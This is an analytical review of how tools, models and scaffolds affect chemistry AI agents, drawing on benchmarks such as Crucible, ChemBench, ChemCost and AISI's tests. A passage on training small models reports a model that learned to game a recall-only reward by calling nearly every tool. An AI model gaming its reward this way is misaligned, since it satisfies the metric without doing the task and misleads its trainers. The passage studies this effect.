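|---|---|---|
| Tools first, then the better model | 0.154 | 0.243 |
| Better model first, then tools | 0.306 | 0.091 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.230 | 0.167 |

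The tools account for 39% of the improvement if they are added before switching models and 77% if they are added after, for an average of 58%. The separate gains are more useful for making a decision. Someone running Nemotron without tools would gain more by adding the toolkit (0.154) than by switching to GLM-5.3 (0.091). Once the toolkit is in place, switching models adds 0.243.

The interaction is much larger than the variation between runs, since no model's overall score had a standard deviation above 0.015 over its three runs with tools. But it nearly disappears when the gains are expressed as ratios, because tools multiplied Nemotron's score by 2.0 and GLM-5.3's by 2.3. The scores are therefore close to what we would see if tools multiplied each model's score without tools by the same factor.

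Nemotron and GLM-5.3 come from different developers and differ in many ways besides strength. The two GPT-OSS models are a closer match because they belong to one family and differ mainly in size. Tools added 0.153 to the smaller model and 0.195 to the larger, an interaction of only 0.042. For the two Gemma models, the interaction was −0.006. The size of the interaction therefore depends heavily on which models are compared.

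### What the tool gain includes

Some of the tool gain comes from Crucible's 50 optimisation tasks and 20 molecular-dynamics tasks, which give no credit without a tool call. Leaving out all 70 lowers the tool gain from 0.154 to 0.141 for Nemotron and from 0.306 to 0.299 for GLM-5.3. The difference between the two models' gains rises slightly, to 0.158, so these tasks don't explain why GLM-5.3 gained more.

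Disabling all tool calls also took away Python, file handling and name lookup, which every Crucible environment provides alongside its chemistry software, so part of the gain comes from general-purpose tools. Some tasks include data files, such as X-ray diffraction patterns. In describing the ablation, Liu and colleagues don't explain how a model could read these files with its tools disabled. If it couldn't, scores on those tasks partly reflect whether the model could see the whole question. The published scores without tools are overall averages, so they don't show which task families gained most.

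Liu and colleagues did not run any closed frontier models. Such models might gain less from tools on some tasks because they can already do more without help. In the ChemAbacus test, Claude Opus 5 counted atoms and estimated simple properties almost without error, so RDKit would add little there. On tasks that need a long simulation, frontier models would probably still gain a lot, as they did with the PHREEQC simulator. The interaction of 0.152 comes from 14 open-weight models, and it could be larger, smaller or negative for the strongest models of late 2026.

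### One call or many decisions

Tools narrow the performance gap between models when a single call produces the answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored within two points of each other once both could call the same reaction predictors. If both models recognise the task and copy the molecule correctly, both match the predictor's accuracy, however much chemistry they know.

When a task needs several decisions, small differences between models can add up. Suppose that two models use the same tools, but one makes each decision correctly 98% of the time and the other 90%, and that a single mistake ruins the answer. On tasks with one decision, their success rates differ by 8 points. On tasks with seven decisions, the first model succeeds 87% of the time (0.98⁷) and the second 48% (0.90⁷), a gap of 39 points.

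Liu, Jia and colleagues built a benchmark for *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning*. It sorts questions by the number of rounds of tool use they need, so it can be used to test this explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. ChemDiffAgent is an 8-billion-parameter model that the team trained to use chemistry tools, and SDAR-8B is the same model before that training.

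| Model | Single call | 2 rounds | 3–5 rounds | 6–7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9 | 98.9 | 76.4 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.6 | 92.0 | 63.3 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.0 | 81.6 | 53.3 | 6.5 |
| ChemDiffAgent | 91.8 | 78.2 | 69.9 | 44.9 |
| SDAR-8B | 23.3 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 8.4 |

Claude Opus 4.7 led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 14 points on questions that needed one call, 17 on those that needed two rounds, 23 on three to five rounds and 38 on six or seven. The gap should grow with more rounds, but independent errors at a constant rate can't explain all of the growth. DeepSeek's 81.6% on two-round questions implies about 90% success per round, or roughly 50% over six or seven rounds, but it scored 6.5%. The same calculation predicts about 96% for Claude, which scored 44.9%. Later decisions must therefore be harder than earlier ones, perhaps because the agent has more results to keep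 track of and combine. Claude and GPT-5.5 also made too few calls on the longest questions, averaging 6.6 and 5.5 rounds when seven were needed.

In Crucible, scores varied most on energy calculations, ranging from 0.186 to 0.814. Every agent had the same quantum-chemistry programs and limited computing time, so much depended on how it used that time. In one task, GLM-5.3 had ten minutes to calculate the energy difference between two forms of a molecule. It ran quick, approximate calculations first, then timed one slow, accurate calculation at 58 seconds before committing the rest of its time. Its answer of −4.8 kilocalories per mole was close enough to the reference value of −5.44 to get full marks. MiMo-V2.6-Flash had five minutes for a similar task and started with two slow calculations. The first used all the time and the second never ran, so the model submitted a guess of +7.0 when the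 reference value was −4.8.

A calculation can also finish normally and still give a bad answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked to calculate the energy barrier for a reaction between a hydroxide ion and fluoromethane. Negative ions hold some of their electrons loosely, and the model chose a mathematical description too compact to represent those electrons. It got a barrier of −12.7 kilocalories per mole, compared with a reference value of −2.7. The model itself identified this problem, but only after it had used up its budget.

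Some failures don't involve chemistry. In one retrosynthesis task, GLM-5.3 found ten routes that passed the benchmark's validity checks, then retyped them instead of copying the file. It closed a bracket too early, after the third route, so the grader couldn't read the answer and gave it a zero.

The best model also varied from task to task. Gemma-4-26B, the weakest model without tools, came second on energy calculations. The optimisation score compares the best yield an agent found with the best expected from the same number of random picks. Ling-3.0-Flash scored highest, with 0.464, even though it ranked twelfth overall, and Nemotron beat GLM-5.3 by 0.418 to 0.333. In the Suzuki tasks, the three best models overall tended to start with XPhos or SPhos, two specialised ligands, and rarely tried the simpler triphenylphosphine, which had the highest average yield in most of these tasks. Knowing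 which ligands chemists often favour may have led the stronger models to test too narrow a range.

Having tools doesn't separate models if none of the tools fits the task. Crucible's synthesis environment has a route planner but no yield predictor, and Nemotron and GLM-5.3 both scored 0.180 on yield prediction, below the 0.26 an agent would have scored by answering 83% every time. The models' scores were also close on turning procedures into protocols (0.629 to 0.715), probably because the written procedure already contains most of the answer. When both models have tools, about 70% of GLM-5.3's lead over Nemotron comes from four other task families: designing molecules, identifying structures from spectra, interpreting other instrument data, and calculating acidities and hydration energies.

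### Training small models to use tools

Another way to make up for a weaker model is to train it to use the tools. CACTUS, an agent from 2024, connected open-weight models to ten chemical tools, but such training was not its main focus. *CheMatAgent* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included those ten in a collection of 137 tools and introduced ChemToolBench, a set of questions for training and testing models on using the tools.

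A language model wrote each multi-tool question by first picking the tools and writing a chain of calls, then writing a question that the chain would answer. The team checked the results by hand. One typical question asks for a compound's PubChem identifier (CID) and then for its molecular weight "using the retrieved CID", which nearly states the two calls needed. The multi-tool chemistry set has 1,623 questions for training and 200 for the final test, each needing two to six calls.

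CheMatAgent uses one model to plan which tools to call and another to fill in the details of each call. Two more models score partial plans and final answers while the system searches through alternative sequences of calls. In this system, the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered about 72% of the test questions correctly, compared with 15% when it was untrained and ran in an ordinary loop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far stronger general model at the time, scored 57%.

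Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, dropped the search and the three extra models. In August 2026 they reported results from training a single small model, first on worked examples of correct tool use and then by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning works as it did for ether0, but the reward compares the model's calls with the reference chain:

- precision *P* = matching calls / all calls the model made
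- recall *R* = matching calls / all calls in the reference chain
- F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The team also tried rewarding recall alone, and the model learned to call almost everything. It averaged 18 calls per question, while the reference chains averaged about three, and in 97% of cases it ran out of calls before answering. Rewarding F1 instead solved the problem, because an agent that makes 18 calls to cover a three-call chain has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, which gives an F1 of 0.29.

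The table shows the percentage of final answers judged correct after each kind of training.

| Training | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 24.5 | 53.0 |
| Worked examples only | 65.5 | 69.5 | 65.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 60.0 | 62.5 | 57.0 |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 68.5 | 64.0 | 68.0 |

After training, the models scored close together, including the one with only 4 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from the worked examples. Adding reinforcement learning helped both Qwen models but lowered Llama's score by 5.5 points, even though Llama chose its tools slightly more accurately afterwards. The reward did not depend on the final answer, so that stage did not train the model to report its results well. The drop amounts to 11 of 200 answers, so it could also be partly chance.

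Part of the apparent benefit of training comes from the scaffold. Untrained Qwen-2.5-7B scored 22.5% in Wu and colleagues' set-up, where only about half of its tool calls were in a readable format. The same untrained model scored 54.0% with Dariani and colleagues' prompt, which included a worked example and told the model to take one step at a time. Training then raised the score to 68.5%, so the change of scaffold accounted for about two-thirds of the 46-point gain. For Llama, it accounted for less than ten of the 49 points, and training accounted for most of the rest.

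### Tool strength or practice for the test?

The most striking result of this kind comes from ChemDiffAgent (October 2026), which scored 91.8% on single-call questions, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (90.9%) and GPT-5.5 (70.6%) running in a standard loop with the same tools. Instead of writing from left to right like an ordinary language model, ChemDiffAgent fills in a block of 64 masked tokens, easiest tokens first. It can therefore write the overall form of a tool call before completing the molecule inside it. Liu, Jia and colleagues trained it on successful runs by a stronger model, then on pairs of successful and failed runs.

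ChemDiffAgent's developers credit much of the result to this design. Qwen3-8B, a left-to-right model of the same size, was trained on the same examples and scored 69.1% on single-call questions, compared with 89.0% for ChemDiffAgent at that stage. But the developers built ChemDiffAgent from SDAR-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with additional pretraining, so some of the 20-point difference could come from that pretraining instead of the order in which the model writes.

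How the team selected questions matters more for comparing ChemDiffAgent with frontier models. The team kept a single-call question only if a model given only the correct tool could call it and get the reference answer. This removed questions on which the tool was wrong. In the ChemToolAgent study, by contrast, errors by the reaction predictors limited both agents to 42% on retrosynthesis. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% on retrosynthesis in the new benchmark, probably in large part because the team had removed the questions the tool got wrong.

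A high score on these questions therefore shows that a model can operate a tool known to work. The tool does the chemistry, and the model learns in training to call it in the expected way. SDAR-8B had the same tools and scored only 23.3%, so the tools alone were far from enough. But the paper does not test ChemDiffAgent without tools, so the gain from tools after training is unknown.

Results on the longer questions suggest that some of what ChemDiffAgent learned was specific to the benchmark. It tied with Claude on questions that needed six or seven rounds but trailed it by 21 points on questions that needed only two. On the longest questions, it made almost exactly the expected number of calls, while Claude tended to stop early. ChemDiffAgent may have learned how long such chains usually are by practicing on chains from the same source. Better planning could also explain the result, but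 its weak score on short questions would then be harder to explain.

Testing a model on unfamiliar tools can help separate general skill from practice. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ChemToolBench's chemistry questions and tested it on materials science questions, which use different tools. Its F1 for choosing tools on multi-step questions rose from 30% to 75%, while GPT-4o-mini scored 49%. The model had evidently learned more than the names of the chemistry tools. But the same procedure produced both sets of questions, so the test doesn't show how Llama would handle a task that a chemist wrote without a chain of tool calls in mind.

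### A task without a ready-made chain

*Can Agents Price a Reaction?*, published in May 2026, tests agents on a task closer to ordinary laboratory work. In its benchmark, ChemCost, agents estimate the cost of a reaction's ingredients per gram of product. Every agent has the same four tools, which identify chemicals, look up suppliers' quotes, calculate molecular weights and do arithmetic. The quotes come from a fixed database of 230,775 prices, so each of the 1,427 reactions has one correct answer.

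The calculation assumes one millimole of the ingredient that runs out first. For each ingredient, the reaction needs *eM*/1,000 grams, where *M* is the ingredient's molar mass in grams per mole and *e* is the number of moles needed per mole of the ingredient that runs out first. The agent must buy the smallest pack that contains enough. Suppose the packs cost 60 dollars in total, and the product has a molar mass of 200 grams per mole and a yield of 80%. The reaction then makes 0.16 grams, so the answer is 375 dollars per gram. Choosing one wrong pack can make the answer wrong even if the agent identifies every chemical correctly.

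The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, came within 25% of the correct cost on 50.6% of reactions, and GPT-5 did so on 38.3%. GPT-5.4 Mini managed 11.5% with the same tools. Three models with specialised chemistry training scored only 1.2%, 0% and 0%, because they hardly used the tools. One of these was ChemLLM-20B, whereas a ChemLLM model that Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned on ChemToolBench answered 53% of that benchmark's multi-tool questions correctly. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that knowing chemistry does not enable a small model to use tools, and that training can teach it to use them in a familiar format.

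Most of the leading models made more tool calls in failed runs than in successful ones, by 52% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7% for Kimi K2.5. Harder reactions require more calls, and agents also fail on them more often, with accuracy falling from 42% on single-step reactions to 16% on three-step ones, so the difference doesn't prove that searching longer caused the failures. Even so, allowing more calls won't help an agent that keeps requesting prices without settling on a pack.

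ChemCost also varied how the reactions were written. With alternative names for the chemicals, Qwen3.5-Plus's rate of answers within 10% of the correct cost fell only slightly, from 34.6% to 30.9%. Rewriting the reaction as prose or adding the kinds of errors that scanning produces cut it to 18.5%. The toolkit can look up names but can't repair a garbled procedure, so the model had to interpret the procedure without help from a tool.

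### How much depends on the scaffold?

If tools leave large differences between models, a better scaffold might still reduce them. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B in two scaffolds. One gave the model access to tools, and the other also told it to describe its approach before and after using them (Science News, *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*).

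The team gave each model separate questions that tested its knowledge and reasoning in each area, then estimated its abilities with item response theory. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−*b*)). A model has a 50% chance if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. The team then predicted whether an agent would succeed from these estimated abilities, the task and the scaffold.

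Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the area and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Every run included tools, so these figures don't compare the model with its tools. The scaffold's share is low partly because the two scaffolds were so similar. Its share would have been larger if the comparison had included a scaffold as awkward as the one that held Qwen-2.5-7B to 22.5%.

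*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) made a broader comparison of coding agents, using runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. When two models ran in the same two scaffolds, changing the scaffold changed which model did better in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both close. A better scaffold can therefore raise a weak model's score, but at least in coding, it seldom lifts that model above a stronger one in the same scaffold.

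The same kind of calculation gives a very different result when the tools vary. In a simple analysis of variance on Crucible's 28 overall scores, whether the agent has tools accounts for about 81% of the variation, the choice of model for 15% and the interaction for 4%. Tools account for the largest share because the comparison is between a full toolkit and none, while the 14 models are fairly close in strength. If every agent had the toolkit, as in Ríos-García and colleagues' study, tools would account for none of the variation, however much the agents relied on them.

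Ríos-García and colleagues also looked at how the agents reasoned. The agent ignored evidence it had gathered in 68% of the runs they examined, and it changed its mind after a result contradicted its hypothesis in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement. Crucible contains similar cases. For example, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ranked a structure first after a tool had correctly reported that the structure had the wrong molecular formula.

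Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether more guidance would help by inserting steps from earlier successful runs into an agent's context before it started. One or two correct steps were enough to improve results on routine work, such as building a model to predict a property. The agents improved at identifying unknown compounds and planning syntheses only when they received all but the last step or two of a successful run.

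## How do language models compare with chemists?

Chemists, like agents, combine knowledge with tools, such as software for drawing structures and searching databases. We can therefore test how far a language model's own knowledge goes by giving it and chemists the same questions, but letting only the chemists use tools. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) did this in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* with ChemBench, a collection of 2,788 questions on undergraduate and graduate chemistry.

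### The ChemBench study

The team compiled 1,039 of the questions by hand, from sources such as university exams and exercise sheets, and generated the other 1,749 semi-automatically. All but 244 are multiple choice. At least two scientists besides the contributor reviewed each question.

Nineteen volunteers answered ChemBench-Mini, a 236-question subset of ChemBench that covers topics more evenly and favours advanced questions. Of the 16 who described their background, 13 were doctoral students, two had gone beyond a first postdoctoral post and one had a bachelor's degree. On part of the subset, the volunteers could search the web and use ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules, but they could not consult a language model or another person. They could not skip questions.

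The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered almost twice as many questions correctly as the best volunteer. Many other models beat the volunteers' average, and the open-weight Llama-3.1-405B came close to the leading closed models.

### Stored knowledge and missing facts

This result is mostly evidence that the capability comes from the model. o1-preview had no tools, yet it outscored the volunteers, who could use the web for some of the questions. Larger models also tended to score higher, which makes sense if storing many facts takes many parameters. However, larger models often have other advantages, such as more training data.

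Long reasoning seems to have contributed little to ChemBench scores. Runcie and colleagues point out that the reasoning model o1 scored 64%, barely above GPT-4o's 61%. Reasoning models did far better than GPT-4o on ChemIQ, the group's own set of questions about molecular structures, which gives no answer options. ChemBench mainly measures chemical knowledge because, as Runcie and colleagues note, a model can often answer multiple-choice questions by eliminating the wrong options, without any chemical reasoning.

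The models did worse on questions that depended on specific facts they had not memorised. PaperQA2, a FutureHouse agent that searches scientific papers before answering, did not solve this problem. Mirza and colleagues think this is because the facts are hard to find in papers. The volunteers answered these questions using specialised databases, such as PubChem and Gestis (which covers hazardous substances), where the facts are easier to find.

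If that explanation is right, PaperQA2 had the wrong tool for the task, as ChemCrow did for predicting properties. ChemToolAgent's apparent gains from PubChem make the explanation plausible. But Mirza and colleagues do not report testing an agent with access to the databases the volunteers used, so it is unknown how much those databases would have helped.

According to Körner in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, published by the University of Jena, the team tested two agents with external tools, and neither matched the best models. This doesn't mean that tools lowered the scores. The team ran PaperQA2 in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview, so PaperQA2 used a different underlying model from o1-preview.

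### What the best models got wrong

o1-preview correctly predicted the number of signals in a molecule's NMR spectrum only 22% of the time. The number depends on symmetry, because atoms in equivalent positions share a signal. For example, *para*-xylene and *meta*-xylene are both benzene rings with two methyl groups attached. In *para*-xylene, the methyl groups sit opposite each other, all four ring hydrogens are equivalent, and the hydrogen spectrum has two signals. In *meta*-xylene, the methyl groups are closer together, the ring hydrogens fall into three kinds, and the spectrum has four signals. A chemist can see this symmetry in a drawing, but the SMILES strings, Cc1ccc(C)cc1 and Cc1cccc(C)c1, differ only in the position of one letter.

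The volunteers saw drawings while the models received SMILES, so the test required the models to interpret the SMILES as well as understand NMR. An agent could use software to find the equivalent atoms. Later reasoning models read SMILES much better than the models of 2024 did, so the 22% is probably out of date.

Mirza and colleagues found that the models' accuracy did not depend on how complex the molecules were. They take this as a sign that the models relied on similarity to molecules in their training data instead of working through the structures. That may be true, but a model that gets most questions wrong can show the same pattern, because its accuracy has little room to fall as the molecules become more complex.

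Mirza and colleagues also tested whether models share chemists' preferences among molecules. In an earlier study, 35 medicinal chemists had quickly chosen which molecule in a pair they would pursue in the early stages of a drug search. On 1,000 of these choices, the models often matched the chemists no better than chance, even though the chemists had agreed with one another reasonably well. Nobody checked which molecules would have made better drugs, so the test measures only agreement with chemists. Still, an assistant that chooses molecules for chemists to pursue would need some of this judgement, and the team suggests training models on such preferences.

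Most models were also poor at judging whether their own answers were correct. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 on seven questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 gave a 1 to the only answer it got right and an average of 4 to the six it got wrong. Seven questions is a very small sample, but most models were poorly calibrated across the wider set as well; Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on average. Poor calibration is a particular problem for agents, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer may not look it up.

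### How strong was the human baseline?

*Behind the ChemBench Paper*, an account by the head of the research group, says the team invited colleagues from its own chemistry department to take part. The sample of 19 volunteers is large enough to show that the models beat this group, but "the best human" means only the best of these volunteers, most of whom were still in training.

The range of topics was another disadvantage for the volunteers. A chemist who got 70% of questions right in her own field and 25% elsewhere would score 34% overall if her field made up a fifth of the test. Five such specialists who divided the questions by field would score 70%, about twice as much. A lead as large as o1-preview's could therefore disappear against a small team.

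Time probably mattered too. The team defined an advanced question as one that takes an expert several minutes or even hours. Answering 236 questions at ten minutes each would take 39 hours, and probably few volunteers spent that long.

The marking also gave no credit for partly correct answers. On a sample of questions from a German exam for people who sell hazardous chemicals, GPT-4 scored 71%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% and the human experts 3%. Guessing on ordinary multiple-choice questions would give much more than 3%, so many of these questions probably had several correct options, all of which had to be selected. The experts were also volunteers who presumably hadn't studied for this exam. The models did poorly on ChemBench's other questions about chemical safety.

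Other features of the study helped the volunteers. They saw molecules as drawings, while the models had to read SMILES strings, and some models lost marks for refusing to answer questions about dangerous substances such as cyanides. ChemBench is good evidence that the best models of 2024 knew more chemistry across the whole subject than a typical doctoral student, but much weaker evidence that they knew more than a specialist with time and a suitable database.

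### Comparisons since ChemBench

The models in Mirza and colleagues' ChemBench study are now about two years old, and a score reported elsewhere as a ChemBench score may not be the study's overall result. *ChemLLM* (2024) introduced a different benchmark called ChemBench, with 4,100 multiple-choice questions about molecules and reactions. Hu and colleagues give ChemBench scores of 71% for GPT-4 and 61% for Claude 3.5, but those are their scores on the German safety exam in Mirza and colleagues' study.

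Newer tests cover more of what chemists do at work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared leading models released up to October 2025 with PhD-level experts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of experiments. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions based on photographs and instrument readings, and *BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models understand images and videos of laboratory work.

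The table separates tests of chemistry knowledge from tests of planning and carrying out laboratory work. Scores are percentages, except in Lin and colleagues' test, which is scored out of 100 points.

| Comparison | What it measures | People tested | People's score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirza and colleagues | Knowing chemistry | 19 volunteers, mostly doctoral students | Best volunteer about half the best model's score | Almost twice the best volunteer's |
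| Hu and colleagues | Knowing chemistry and reasoning about it | Human experts | 36.3 | 27.8 |
| AISI, chemistry questions | Mostly knowing, some planning | PhD-level experts | 48 | Above the experts |
| AISI, chemistry troubleshooting | Planning: what to do when an experiment goes wrong | PhD-level experts | 38 | Above the experts |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Planning: predicting results | Experts in three sciences | About 20 | 26 |
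| Li and colleagues | Planning: deciding what to do from evidence | Five PhD participants | 45.9 | 43.7 |
| Lin and colleagues | Seeing and locating things, as needed to carry out work | Three chemists | 93.3 | 59.2 |

The word "expert" can refer to very different people. When describing how hard their questions are, Hu and colleagues define domain experts as chemistry majors at leading universities. Their expert baseline of 36.3% may therefore come from students rather than professional chemists.

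### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's chemistry test has more than 280 questions on general knowledge, laboratory techniques, experiment design and the output of computational tools. The questions are private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training, and open-ended, so models cannot answer by eliminating options. The test therefore avoids two weaknesses of ChemBench.

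In its summary, AISI reports that models outperform PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology. The largest leads it reports are in biology, and it describes chemistry as "quickly catching up". The best models scored about 61%, which is 60% higher than the biology experts' average of 38%. On troubleshooting, the best score was about 84%, almost 90% higher than the biology baseline of 44%.

Every leading model AISI tested beat the experts at troubleshooting. Troubleshooting is closer to practical work than an exam is, but the person asking has already noticed the problem and described it in words. Language models graded the answers, and AISI says it is still working on checking such graders.

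AISI also had models write full laboratory protocols, and confirmed in a laboratory that some were feasible. Those tasks were all in biology, so they give little direct evidence about chemistry. No AISI post up to late October 2026 has a title that indicates a newer comparison with chemists.

### Predicting results before running an experiment

For SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues wrote 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025, so that models could not have learned the results in training. The questions cover 33 fields, ten of them in chemistry. Scores were low overall. Experts got about 20% right and the models between 14% and 26%, so some models did slightly better than the experts.

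The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Each person and model also rated how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models got about 20% right whatever rating they gave. Expert predictions could help a chemist decide which experiments to skip, but the models' ratings would be almost useless for that decision. These figures combine physics, biology and chemistry, so the results for chemistry alone could differ.

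Sehwag and colleagues also tested whether missing information was the problem. They gave the models relevant background that experts had selected from earlier papers, roughly what a perfect literature-search tool would provide. Accuracy rose by only about three percentage points on average, and it often fell when models wrote their own background notes. Better access to papers would therefore not have made these models good at predicting experiments.

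On SynthBench, a simple statistical model trained on Onepot's own data beat the language models overall. Wang and colleagues did not test chemists, who might also have lost to that model without access to the company's records.

### Decisions at the bench

Li and colleagues drew their questions from real laboratory records. Each question describes an experiment, shows evidence such as a photograph, spectrum or instrument screen, and asks what is happening or what to do next. On 100 questions about organic synthesis, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five PhD participants averaged 45.9%. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%. Seven of the eight models beat the undergraduates' average.

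With five people in each group, a 2.2-point gap is too small to show that the PhD participants were better than Opus. Newer models have replaced both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and may well have passed the PhD average.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers using detailed marking schemes written by experts. Two experts regraded a sample of Opus's answers, and their average marks were within 1.4 points of the automatic ones in every category. Li and colleagues don't describe a similar check on the human participants' answers. If the model graders favoured long, fluent answers, as ChemCrow's GPT-4 grader did, they could have marked people's brief answers too low.

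To test whether the models were using the images, the team swapped in images from other questions. The average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models evidently relied on the images, although some of the drop may have come from the wrong images misleading them.

In about three-quarters of the errors that experts found in the three best models' answers, the model either misread the evidence or gave an explanation or recommendation that conflicted with it. In one case, the model was asked how to sample a mixture of solid and liquid to find out what the mixture contained. The right approach was to take the sample while stirring, so that it included both solid and liquid, and then dissolve it in methanol. The model instead proposed removing the solid and analysing only the clear liquid. That is a common way to prepare a sample, but here it would have missed whatever was in the solid.

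Each question ends after a single decision, so the test doesn't show whether a model would notice that its advice had failed and revise it, as a chemist would have to.

### Seeing and handling equipment

Chemists had their largest lead over language models in Lin and colleagues' test of 1,000 questions about laboratory images and videos. Three chemists who had not helped write the questions averaged 93.3 points, while Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 28 models, scored 59.2.

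Models came closest to the chemists when following a procedure. When putting the steps of a video in order, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9 and the chemists scored 95.0. The gap was widest when models had to mark the exact part of the equipment to operate, such as the tip of a stopcock. The chemists scored 88.0 on this task, Opus scored 34.5, and the models averaged 9.7. Knowledge of chemistry was little help, since the two models with specialised chemistry training scored 28.4 and 30.1 overall, lower than most general-purpose models.

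The team's method of choosing questions probably raised the human score. Reviewers attempted each draft question without seeing the answer, and the team removed a third of the drafts, including ones that reviewers found ambiguous or too specialised. That left questions that experts could agree on. But this can't explain most of the gap, because many of the models' answers were far from correct.

Lin and colleagues also gave three models expert-written captions for the videos. With these captions, the models' scores roughly doubled on ordering the steps of videos about 50 seconds long. This suggests that the models could order the steps once they had a description, and that they mainly struggled to extract the steps from the video. A separate vision tool that produced equally good descriptions might therefore help a great deal. However, the experts used the videos' narration to write the captions,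 so some captions may have nearly given away the answer.

None of the comparisons in the table required a person or a model to carry out an experiment, unlike Yeow and colleagues' comparison on real reactions. Coscientist and ChemCrow used robots to make compounds, but their developers did not have chemists attempt the same tasks.

Poor vision limits an agent more in some laboratories than in others. A model that controls a liquid-handling robot can refer to each well of a plate by its number, so it doesn't need to find anything in an image. In Coscientist's coupling reactions, people moved the plates between instruments, so GPT-4 didn't have to do the kind of task on which the models in Lin and colleagues' test did worst. An agent working in an ordinary laboratory would need either much better vision or a person to do the tasks that require it.

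## What should forecasts of chemical capability track?

Chemistry agents improve when developers release better models, when chemists build better software and when someone connects the two. A forecaster has to decide which of these to track, and whether developers' published tests are useful for measuring any of them.

### Three predictions

If tools set the limit, an agent's results should follow the accuracy and availability of chemistry software. They should jump when someone connects a new tool, then stay flat until better software appears, whichever model the agent uses. If the model sets the limit, results should follow general progress in AI, and each new generation of models should improve every kind of chemistry task at about the same time. If tools and model multiply each other's effects, a better model should also make existing tools more useful, so an agent could keep improving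 even with software that hasn't changed in years.

A simple formula connects these predictions. Let *u* be the probability that the model uses a tool properly, which includes choosing it, setting it up and reporting the result. Let *a* be the probability that the tool, properly used, gives the right answer. If the agent needs both, then

success rate = *u* × *a*.

Suppose a better model raises *u* from 0.6 to 0.9. If the tool is right 95% of the time (*a* = 0.95), the success rate rises from 57% to about 86%. If the tool is right 42% of the time, the success rate rises from 25% to 38%, and no further improvement in the model can take it past 42%. The lower of *u* and *a* limits the success rate more. The formula doesn't account for models that catch a tool's mistakes or solve the problem unaided, both of which would raise the success rate.

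### The predictions against the record

Some results from 2024 are consistent with tools setting the limit. GPT-4o's score on reaction prediction rose from 12% to 78% when ChemToolAgent connected it to IBM's predictors, and on one-step retrosynthesis both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 42%, the same score as the best dedicated predictor. Forecasts for those tasks should have tracked the predictors. But a new tool doesn't improve every model's score. On ChemArgus, the same vision tool more than doubled GLM-5.2's score and lowered Claude Opus 5's.

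OpenAI's safety ratings seem to contain another jump, but they fit general progress at least as well as they fit a jump caused by tools. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025), the company decided to treat a product that could browse the web and run code as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The rating means that a model might give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The product also ran on a new model, so its rating can't isolate the effect of the tools. In August, OpenAI gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, its new general reasoning model. By July 2026, the rating covered all three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, including the cheapest.

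But general progress has not improved performance on every task at once. The best models of late 2026 read molecular structures almost perfectly without tools, but they still predict poorly whether a given reaction will work. Progress in biology is also uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. GPT-6 Astra set a record on one set of virology questions, but it roughly matched its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test about human pathogens and scored 61.6% on a test of advanced biology, down from Sol's 67.6%. On a task that required an agent to rebuild published biological AI models, a version of Astra trained without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster who tracked only the advanced biology test would have concluded that the new model was worse.

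In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described mixed changes in biology rather than a distinct improvement. Evidently, a new version number does not reliably indicate progress in any one science.

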